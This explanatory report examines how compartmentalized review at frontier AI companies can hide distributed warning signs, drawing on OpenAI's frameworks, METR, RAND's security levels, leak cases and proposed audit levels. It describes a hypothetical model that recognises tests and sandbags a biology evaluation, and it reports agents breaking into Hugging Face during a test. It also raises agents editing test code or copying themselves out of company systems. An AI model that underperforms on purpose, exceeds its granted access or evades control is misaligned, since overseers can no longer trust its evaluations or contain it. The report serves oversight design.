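# Compartmentalized review and the blind spots it creates in frontier AI oversight

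## How AI companies divide the work of review

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, check those models for danger during training and before and after release. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it deceives its users, and whether a thief could copy it. The companies split this work because it is too varied for one team and much of it involves trade secrets. Under compartmentalized review, each reviewer sees one part of the system and little of what the others see.

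A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company is about to release a new model. A security engineer notices that a coding agent (a copy of the model that carries out computer tasks on its own) has opened a folder of settings for the company's test software. The engineer closes the ticket because the agent had permission to read the folder and agents open unrelated folders every day. A tester finds that the model scores four points lower than its predecessor on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, which is within the usual noise, though it does better on nearly everything else. An alignment researcher, who studies whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended, reads samples of its written reasoning and finds a few that comment on the name of the file a question came in. An outside evaluator, hired for two weeks to test for deception, notes in an appendix that the model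 acts a little more cautiously inside the standard test software than in ordinary chat.

Anyone who knew all four facts would suspect that the model has learned what a test looks like and is underperforming on purpose. That would make the biology score too low, and the release decision rests on that score. The suspicion might be wrong, since each fact has an innocent explanation and the four explanations could all be true at once. It would be easy to check by renaming the test files, running the biology test again and comparing the scores, but nobody does this because nobody has all four facts. Real cases are messier, though OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, describes early signs that reached different teams weeks apart.

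In a distributed anomaly, several reviewers each hold a sign of a danger, but each sign alone is too weak to prompt action. One possible answer is whole-system visibility, which a company has if at least one person or body can examine evidence from every part of its AI work together. Another is an integrator, a person, team, rule or tool whose job is to combine what separate reviewers know. A company can have either without the other. For example, a board committee may have the right to see everything, but nobody may have the job of looking. Or software may compare alerts from every team, even though no person is allowed to read them all.

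Some other terms come from government secrecy. A compartment is information that only people on a named list may see, and reading someone in means formally giving them access to it. Need-to-know is the rule that people may see information only if their assigned task requires it. This rule works poorly for distributed anomalies, because the security engineer in the invented case would have had no reason to ask for the biology score without first hearing about it.

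### Why reviewers see only a part

Secrecy excludes people who would otherwise review the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires need-to-know access for models rated High on those capabilities. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and safety recommendations, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. In 2026, RAND, an American research institute, published a five-step scale for keeping the techniques behind AI models secret.

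Specialization can divide review even when no one restricts access to information. A biologist could read security tickets without realizing that a settings folder mattered, and most biologists would never open the tickets. When OpenAI formed a board committee on safety in 2024, it named separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI later acknowledged in an update that safety and security took the work of many teams, and described a reorganization meant to connect them better.

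External evaluators are outside organizations that test an AI company's models or review its safety claims. Their contracts usually limit the review to certain questions, dates, systems or documents. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. They add that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

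These causes overlap, since a company may draw a contract narrowly to protect a secret, but they call for different remedies. If a company opened every file to every reviewer, blind spots from secrecy would shrink, but those from specialization would remain and might even grow, because everyone would have more to read and no better idea of what to look for. The outside evaluator would have the files, but the contract would still cover only one question and allow two weeks to answer it.

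### Who reviews what at OpenAI

OpenAI's published arrangements are one example. Its security staff watch logs of logins, network traffic and alerts around the clock, with someone always on call. Capability evaluators measure what a model can do in the three areas that the *Preparedness Framework* tracks most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Alignment researchers look for deception and similar behavior. Once a model is public, platform safety teams monitor how people use it and report what they learn to the "upstream" safety teams, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

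Companies also divide review by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate groups of protections for research, internal use and public release, and treats incident response separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes one incident response plan for AI safety and another for cybersecurity. An agent that enters systems it should not access could plausibly fall under both plans.

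OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already lists the danger in the invented case, deliberate underperformance on tests, which it calls "sandbagging." It places sandbagging in a set of research categories, which the company studies but does not yet track as closely as the main three. The framework suggests testing in a way that overcomes the sandbagging or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Both tasks fall to the people who run the capability tests, but in the invented case other people have most of the grounds for suspicion.

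The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, is the closest thing the company has to an internal integrator. For each release the framework covers, the group reads a report on the model's capabilities and another on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms and makes the final decision. Under the framework, that decision can go ahead without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

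The group can connect only the information it receives. In the invented case, the capabilities report would contain the biology score, but the group wouldn't see the settings folder unless the security engineer had thought a closed ticket worth passing on. The group is supposed to review "all other relevant materials" under the framework, but somebody has to recognize a document as relevant before sending or requesting it.

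An earlier beta version of the framework gave much of this collecting to a dedicated Preparedness team. OpenAI told the team to draw on Safety Systems, Security and other groups and to synthesize the evidence in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post, relays an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Its evaluators moved into other groups, which may bring them closer to the people who build safeguards, but it is unclear who now collates the evidence.

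OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the company's management. It is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. The Foundation said in September 2026, when the researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee, that its remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others.

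On paper, the committee can see nearly the whole system, but its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that quotes Kolter's testimony, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone specifically to support this oversight. A few part-time directors are unlikely to come across a closed security ticket unless someone brings it to them.

### What outsiders may examine

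AI companies also use external evaluators, whose scopes have been changing quickly. Until recently, these evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is itself an evaluator that looks for models working covertly against their developers, so it has an interest in wider access. OpenAI has generally divided outside testing by type of risk. For GPT-5, it arranged separate assessments of areas such as long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended because the outside teams choose their own methods, but each assessment covers a particular capability.

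A review can also cover only part of a document. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a review of the automated research section of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Two months earlier, METR had described a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise revealed several new vulnerabilities, so a narrow review can be productive.

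In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organizations would assess its models and safeguards under protocols that include a secure on-site environment. Their scopes are narrow in different directions:

- Apollo has six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will follow one concern, whether models subvert attempts to align or control them, through training, testing and internal use.
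- METR has almost the reverse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities in looking for misaligned behavior, but within a single large training run.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well selected internal tests catch deception and similar behavior. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

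Transluce says that its access is not "employee-level". It may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps internal, although the Safety and Security Committee will receive its findings unredacted. Apollo's scope looks the most promising for detecting a distributed anomaly, because it covers several stages of development. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI has narrowed the pilot and that the limits could prevent a definite finding.

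Outside review can cover a whole company rather than one model, as it did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they themselves used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved.

### Evaluators keep compartments too

An evaluator with access to confidential information from several AI companies has to restrict how that information is shared within its own organization. METR described its restrictions in February 2026. They are mainly meant to prevent leaks, in conversation or through its computer systems, but they also limit what a disloyal insider would know. METR even warns its staff against confirming that it does not have access to something, because a denial also reveals information.

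| METR's rule | What it protects | What it can stop a colleague from noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", label channels and documents | Facts such as which companies METR works with, and when | That another project bears on their own |
| Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its maker as the "playful-panda lab" | The developer's identity, if someone overhears | That two odd results come from the same developer |
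| Only staff on an evaluation can see its transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did | The behavior and abilities of an unreleased model | That a trick they saw in one model also appears in another |
| Each evaluation has a secret copy of the relevant code, open only to the people working on it | Details of the model or the test that the code might reveal | That another team has had to work around the same strange behavior |

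The drawbacks in the last column are inferences from the rules. METR has not reported missing a danger in any of these ways, and it eases the restrictions by sharing its methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff. It also sends logs from most of its platforms to one system that searches them for hijacked accounts and unauthorized access. Its published rules don't describe a similar way to bring together reports of strange model behavior from separate evaluations.

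METR had good reason to compartmentalize sensitive material. In May 2026, attackers were probing its public systems while a bug in one of them exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data to anyone who worked out how to exploit it (METR, 2026). The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

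Another incident that spring had less to do with barriers between projects. In March an intruder stole a METR key for using public AI models and ran up about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR had been getting this usage through free credits, which had no spending limit that might have set off an alarm. Staff were slow to notice because their large evaluations of unreleased models constantly produced strange errors, many of them meaningless, so a few more did not stand out. The usage dashboard also failed to show every user when the system was turning requests away, so a gap in visibility played some part. But the key gave access only to public models, which METR guards lightly, and no barrier between projects hid the theft.

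## The case for tighter compartments

Security specialists see compartments between reviewers as protection, and many think AI companies have too few. An employee who can read everything could also expose everything, whether by selling secrets, talking too freely at a conference or clicking a malicious link. A company can't tell in advance who will do this, so these specialists argue that it should limit how much any one person can expose.

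*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest version of this argument. It covers "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a way of cleaning data. It calls compartmentalization the "central organizing principle" for protecting them. The report describes what it would take to keep an insight from a given kind of attacker, and leaves companies to decide which insights are worth that effort.

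Algorithmic insights are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who learned a leading company's methods could skip years of work.

### Why techniques are harder to guard than model weights

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in very large files that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's earlier report on protecting weights (2024) already rules out storing them on laptops at the second of its five security levels.

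Nobody can lock up a technique the same way. It exists in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the heads of the people who use it, many of whom need it to do their jobs. It may also be very short. Participants in RAND's workshop said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

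This makes some crude methods of spying useful again. Nobody could copy a model's weights by looking over an engineer's shoulder, but a few lines of code or a diagram on a whiteboard might be enough to give away a training method. The RAND team cites a 2016 study in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. (3M, which sells privacy screens, sponsored the study.)

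Stolen weights let a thief run one model immediately, but a stolen training method can stay useful for longer because it could improve every model the thief builds afterward. The thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method, so it is far more useful to a large rival laboratory than to a criminal gang.

The RAND team lists 44 ways to steal an insight. It took 38 from the work on weights and added six that matter mainly for insights: watching from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading screens over people's shoulders, drawing secrets out in friendly conversation, learning them from former employees, and tampering with a model's training data so that the model later leaks them. Some of the older methods take new forms. For example, a coding assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may suggest one team's secret code to an engineer on another team.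 Because the assistant has wider access than any of the people using it, the compartments between those people stop working.

### What each level asks for

RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs) are cumulative, and each matches a class of attacker. Each level assumes that the company already protects its weights to a suitable standard.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What compartments look like |
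|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | One amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | None: anyone who can log in can read any team's work |
| ISL2 | One capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | By custom, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Each compartment has a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement; software enforces the list and logs what crosses the boundary |
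| ISL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and the backing of a state | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive material needs two people to open it |
| ISL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and decades of state groundwork | The top compartments have separate premises, suppliers and staff, and nobody works in two at once |

RAND hedges the top level: a company at ISL5 could only "plausibly" claim to stop most such operations.

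The report follows one fictional request through all the levels. Dr. Chen, a researcher who chooses training data, needs to know how well another team's training recipe, which saves a great deal of computing power, works with different mixes of data. At a company with no protections, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company encrypts and logs its messages, but Dr. Chen, or anyone who stole her password, could still open the other team's files and read the full recipe.

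At ISL2 she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the recipe depends on the data. At ISL3 the two teams have become separate compartments, ALPINE and SUMMIT. ALPINE's owner has to authorize the exchange, and an ALPINE researcher writes a sanitized summary that answers the question without revealing the recipe. The summary goes through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

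ISL4 adds a second approver and a hidden mark that would identify Dr. Chen's copy if it leaked. Software also tracks any document she writes from the summary. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see its origin and destination but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Staff wipe the device afterward.

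At every level, Dr. Chen gets the fact she needs, and from ISL2 upward a thief who broke into her account would get only a summary. This improves security and, at ISL2, requires little more than a conversation between two managers. But the example suits compartments unusually well because, unlike the security engineer with the closed ticket, Dr. Chen knows what she needs and which team has it. At ISL5, the administrators between teams couldn't make the connection for anyone, because they don't see the content of what they relay.

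### Where the experts agreed and where they split

RAND built the levels from expert judgment and a literature search. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and RAND interviewed eight experts at greater length. They rated which attackers could carry out each attack and how well various defenses would work. RAND then compared the two sets of ratings and adjusted levels that seemed too weak or too strong.

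The result is a careful record of what informed people expect, and RAND describes it as a starting point. It can't show how often an ISL3 company would actually lose a secret. The result also depends on which experts took part. RAND lists four participants under security engineering, four under security leadership, three under human intelligence (spying through people), and one each under AI research and AI safety.

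The participants strongly agreed that protecting insights takes fairly sophisticated compartments, and that insiders and spies are the main danger. They also largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2, but split over expensive physical measures such as soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Those from intelligence work mostly thought such measures were essential against a hostile state, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

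Both sides largely accepted that strong security was necessary and that it would slow research, strain collaboration and change a company's culture. They disagreed most sharply about whether the benefit outweighed these drawbacks at a particular company. There is no general answer, because it depends on how valuable the company's secrets are and who wants them. RAND expects the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3 and to reshape the organization at ISL4 and ISL5, where staff could face travel restrictions and, at ISL5, might have to live on site.

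### Safety oversight is missing from the costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit their report to protecting secrets. They weigh the costs of compartments to research, collaboration and daily working life, but do not discuss how compartments would affect safety oversight. They come closest at ISL5, where they concede that a ban on working in two compartments is "particularly challenging" because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. They don't mention safety reviewers, who have the same need.

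A few of the measures could help a reviewer. ISL2 includes protected channels for staff to report security concerns. ISL4 requires people in powerful roles to take vacations and rotate duties, so that a stand-in may notice something wrong. Neither would do much to help reviewers connect the signs of a distributed anomaly.

Other measures would probably hinder reviewers. At ISL3, the monitoring software must raise an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place. Thieves do that, but so would a safety reviewer collecting scattered evidence about a model. A company could choose to exempt the reviewer, but the reviewer could then gather material across compartments without raising an alert, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

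RAND wants a security team at ISL4 to combine weak signals about employees from building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages, and to look for people whose behavior has changed. That team is effectively an integrator. The framework has no equivalent team to combine odd test scores, closed tickets and strange passages of reasoning from a model. A company could fill this gap without giving up the rest of the framework.

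### Thefts and breaches at AI companies

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and its networking hardware. During those months, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

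A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but upheld the theft convictions. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

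The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026), but it went on for about a year. Narrower access would probably have reduced what Ding could take. According to the original 2024 indictment, his job was to write software for graphics processors, yet the stolen pages also covered Google's own Tensor Processing Units and its network cards. But better detection might have limited the theft just as much. Prosecutors said he avoided notice by pasting text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs.

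OpenAI had a smaller loss in 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging system. The New York Times reported the following year that the intruder took details from an employee discussion forum but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. This fits RAND's account of how techniques leak.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of models that companies use internally, collects reports of three lapses at Anthropic within about two months in 2026. In March a misconfigured content system revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Compartments are relevant mainly to the contractor case, where tighter limits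 on that access might have kept the group out. They don't stop someone from publishing a file by mistake, although they can limit how much it contains.

The essay puts the security of frontier companies at roughly the third level of RAND's scale for securing model weights, which should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not hostile states. It also treats the models as possible insiders, since an AI agent with wide access to company systems might try to copy itself out of them. By that reasoning, a company should compartmentalize its agents as well as its staff. Yet one of the essay's main proposals is an inventory of every internal model and what each can access, and somebody would have to be able to see all of it.

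OpenAI has already moved toward tighter compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted sensitive projects to employees cleared for them, under a policy that staff called "tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff were supposed to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared office space. The company also kept some technology on offline systems, put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms and allowed only approved internet connections. It sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained the model on output from OpenAI's models. One person told the newspaper that employees at first had access to either everything or nothing, and that the company later became better at giving people only the parts they needed.

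These measures come from several of RAND's levels. Membership lists appear at ISL2 and ISL3, while fingerprint scanners and offline systems appear at ISL4.

### What governments learned from broad access

Governments have a longer history than AI companies of giving many people access to sensitive information and later regretting it. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables. The cables had little to do with an analyst's work near Baghdad, but Manning could read them because the State Department had put them on a military network with hundreds of thousands of users. This was part of a wider push to share information after the 9/11 Commission criticized need-to-know.

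The State Department cut the link between its cable database and that network. The White House budget office told agencies to limit each person's access to what their job required, and the Pentagon disabled disc-burning on most of its classified computers. In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which set up a task force on insider threats and a steering committee on sharing and safeguarding information. The order kept sharing as a goal, so the government did not fully return to the old rule even after a loss on this scale.

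Manning's superiors had also seen warning signs. One supervisor testified that she had advised against sending Manning to Iraq at all, and another wrote memos about Manning's emotional state. Manning still kept full access until May 2010, after most of the copying was done. The warnings were about distress and outbursts, not leaking, so they would have justified a closer look more than an accusation. A closer look might have ended the access months earlier without any new compartments.

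Edward Snowden's case fits the security view better. Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor in Hawaii, passed a large collection of secret files to journalists in 2013. The House intelligence committee later put the number he removed at about 1.5 million, a figure he disputes. Much of his access came from his work as a system administrator, which let him move files without attracting much notice. Such administrators can get around a compartment that exists only as a list of who is allowed in. At ISL4, RAND's answer is to enforce boundaries through encryption and the operating system, so that even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another's files.

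After Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama proposed replacing both "need to know" and "need to share" with "work-related access", under which people would see everything their role required and nothing more. The NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive tasks and announced that it would cut its administrators by 90%. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively reduced its number of privileged users.

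Snowden's case also shows a drawback of secrecy. He revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized the program. Tighter compartments would have protected many legitimate secrets, but they would also have kept that program hidden.

In Jack Teixeira's case, the failure to act on warnings seems to have mattered at least as much as the breadth of his access. Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and posted classified documents to a Discord chat group until his arrest in April 2023. His unit gave technicians like him intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Air Force inspector general later criticized this practice for making it unclear who needed to know what.

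But colleagues had caught Teixeira taking notes on classified material in September 2022, and supervisors told him the next month to stop looking into intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. Someone saw him doing it again early in 2023. The inspector general found that a few members of the unit knew enough to see a pattern and deliberately held back details from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. If any of them had properly reported what they knew, the leaks might have ended several months sooner. The Air Force disciplined 15 people. After a 45-day review, the Defense Department ordered stricter control of top-secret material and a new office for insider threats.

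### How the odds change with the number of people

The security view has simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. The rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one at an AI company. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.998 multiplied by itself once for each person, and the chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

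- With 20 people, it is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.
- With 500 people, it is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Now suppose the company splits its 500 people into 25 compartments of 20, each holding an equal share of its secrets. The chance of a leak somewhere in the company is still 63%, because the same 500 people work there, but each leak exposes only one compartment's share. If everyone can read everything, the company has a 63% chance each year of losing all its secrets. With compartments, any given secret has a 4% chance of getting out, and losing all 25 shares in one year is almost impossible.

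However, a person with access to every compartment can leak all the company's secrets. If the company adds five reviewers who can see all 25 compartments, and they are as reliable as everyone else, the chance that at least one of them leaks is about 1% a year. This raises the risk to any given secret from about 4% to 5%. The increase matters, but it is small compared with the 63% risk at a company with no compartments.

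The chance of losing everything could be higher, because a spy who knew about the five reviewers would concentrate on them. If that made each of them ten times as likely to leak, the chance would be nearly 10% a year. Leaks aren't independent either, since one phishing campaign or compromised piece of software can affect many people at once. RAND wants separate suppliers for the top compartments partly for that reason. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people can see everything and how well the company protects them. If all 500 employees could, the chance would be back at 63%.

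## The case that someone must see the whole company

Letting a few reviewers see everything makes a leak somewhat more likely, so it is worth doing only if they would catch dangers that narrower reviews miss. The argument that they would goes like this:

1. Some risks come from the way training, evaluation, infrastructure and internal use affect one another.
2. No single review covers all four.
3. Every part can pass its own review while the whole is still dangerous.
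4. So some person or body must examine the parts together.

Three papers from January 2026 provide much of the support for these steps, and METR began a trial of company-level review the following month.

### Risks that cross team boundaries

The clearest examples involve AI systems that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how these systems often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code, editing experimental code or starting training runs.

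These permissions link parts of the company that different people review. If an agent can start a training run, a flaw in today's model could carry over into the next one. If it can edit the code behind a test, it could change the score that evaluators rely on. Kwon and Casper conclude that "no single checkpoint" captures the combined risk, and they count periodic audits as checkpoints. An annual company-wide audit would have the same weakness, because the connections between systems would keep changing after the auditors left.

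At least one evaluation has already turned into a security breach. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, and that METR and Redwood Research later investigated.

Reviewers can find other dangers by examining only one part of the company. If a model will tell any user how to grow a pathogen, a competent biology test can reveal that without the security team's help. It is unclear what share of the total risk comes from combinations, so the argument supports adding a wider review but not dropping the narrow ones.

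### What existing reviews leave out

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed outside assessments of AI companies as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They focused on what models could do and tended to do, and few looked at safety culture or how a company makes decisions about risk. Most assessments also covered only a single point in time, although companies often change their systems afterward.

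Even evaluators with special access may see little. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. "Gray-box" access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. "White-box" access adds all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

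The paper combines these into three access levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, would suit a model much more capable than its predecessors. Time can be short at any level. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

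Limited access mainly leads to false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability. If an evaluator can test only the released product, safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may allow too few test runs for a reliable result. Without the company's own test results and methods, an evaluator is also unlikely to notice what the company overlooked.

But these levels measure how deeply an evaluator can look into one model. In the hypothetical case of the model that underperforms on purpose, an evaluator with white-box access might retrain the model and uncover the missing biology skills. The evaluator would still not know that an agent had opened the test settings, because that was recorded in a security ticket.

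Regulators see even less of internal use, which doesn't generate the complaints, news coverage and independent research that a public product does. Kwon and Casper write that governments can't reliably tell which systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do or whether the company follows its own safety rules. By contrast, American nuclear plants have on-site inspectors with live monitoring data.

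The AI laws and proposals that Kwon and Casper examined left much of this to the companies. As of January 2026, California and New York required summaries of the risks from internal use but had no independent way to verify them. Europe's code of practice let companies decide which changes to a model were big enough to require a new assessment. A proposed federal law would have let regulators demand code and model weights, but the regulators would first have needed to know which company to ask.

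Outside access has since widened. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. That would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't be enough to catch an anomaly whose signs are scattered across the company if nobody inside has pieced them together.

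Evaluators still tend to review a company one part at a time. METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on automated research. METR published them about two weeks apart.

### How every part can pass

Suppose a company divides the review of a new model among three teams:

- Capability evaluators find that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but that filters on the public product block nearly all such requests. They rate the risk as low.
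- Product security staff attack the public service for a month and find no serious weakness.
- Infrastructure staff decide how well to guard the model's weights. Their rules tie the level of protection to the risk rating, so they choose ordinary protection.

Each team has done its job correctly. But a thief who copies the weights doesn't have to copy the filters. The low rating depended on the filters, and the company chose its security based on that rating, so it has given only ordinary protection to weights that would be very dangerous if stolen. Neither team would find this problem by checking its own work again, but anyone who read the first and third reports together could notice it in a few minutes.

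Brundage and colleagues describe a similar mismatch, in which a company secures its public service well but leaves its weights or training systems exposed. They also point out that a model may refuse harmful requests in a single chat but enable harm when agent software lets it use tools over many steps. Conversely, strong controls may make a worrying model safe to use, so a failed test of one part doesn't prove that the whole is dangerous.

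One reply is that engineers routinely build safe systems out of separately tested parts. This works because each test comes with conditions, and somebody checks that the finished system meets them. If the capability report had included the condition "low risk only while the filters are in place", the infrastructure team could have seen that the rating didn't apply to stolen weights. Someone would still have to compare the conditions in each report, but that is far less work than reading everything in the company.

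This works only for conditions that people think to write down. In the hypothetical underperformance case, the biology tester assumed that the model was trying its best. Few testers would list that as a condition, and the evidence against it was in other teams' files. So the argument supports two somewhat different jobs, comparing what the reviews assume and following unexpected leads into any part of the company. The first job requires access to much less secret information than the second.

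### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check a company's safety and security claims using confidential information, then publish their conclusions. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part correctly but wrongly treats it as a guide to the whole.

An auditor might examine a company's flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. An accurate audit might also go out of date when someone gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. To avoid such errors, a lead auditor would combine evidence about AI systems, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing use could reveal a training run that nobody had mentioned.

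The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical length | Access the auditors need | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box tests of several versions of a system, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between written policy and actual practice |
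| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Gray-box tests, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, interviews across teams | Problems in places they didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

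Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year. These estimates are loose, but the sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing.

In the underperformance case, an AAL-1 auditor would be in much the same position as the evaluator the company hired for two weeks. An AAL-2 auditor would look for deliberate underperformance and might find the security ticket if it happened to be in the sample. Only an AAL-3 auditor could open any ticket at will. In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon, so nobody could yet provide the level that best fits the argument.

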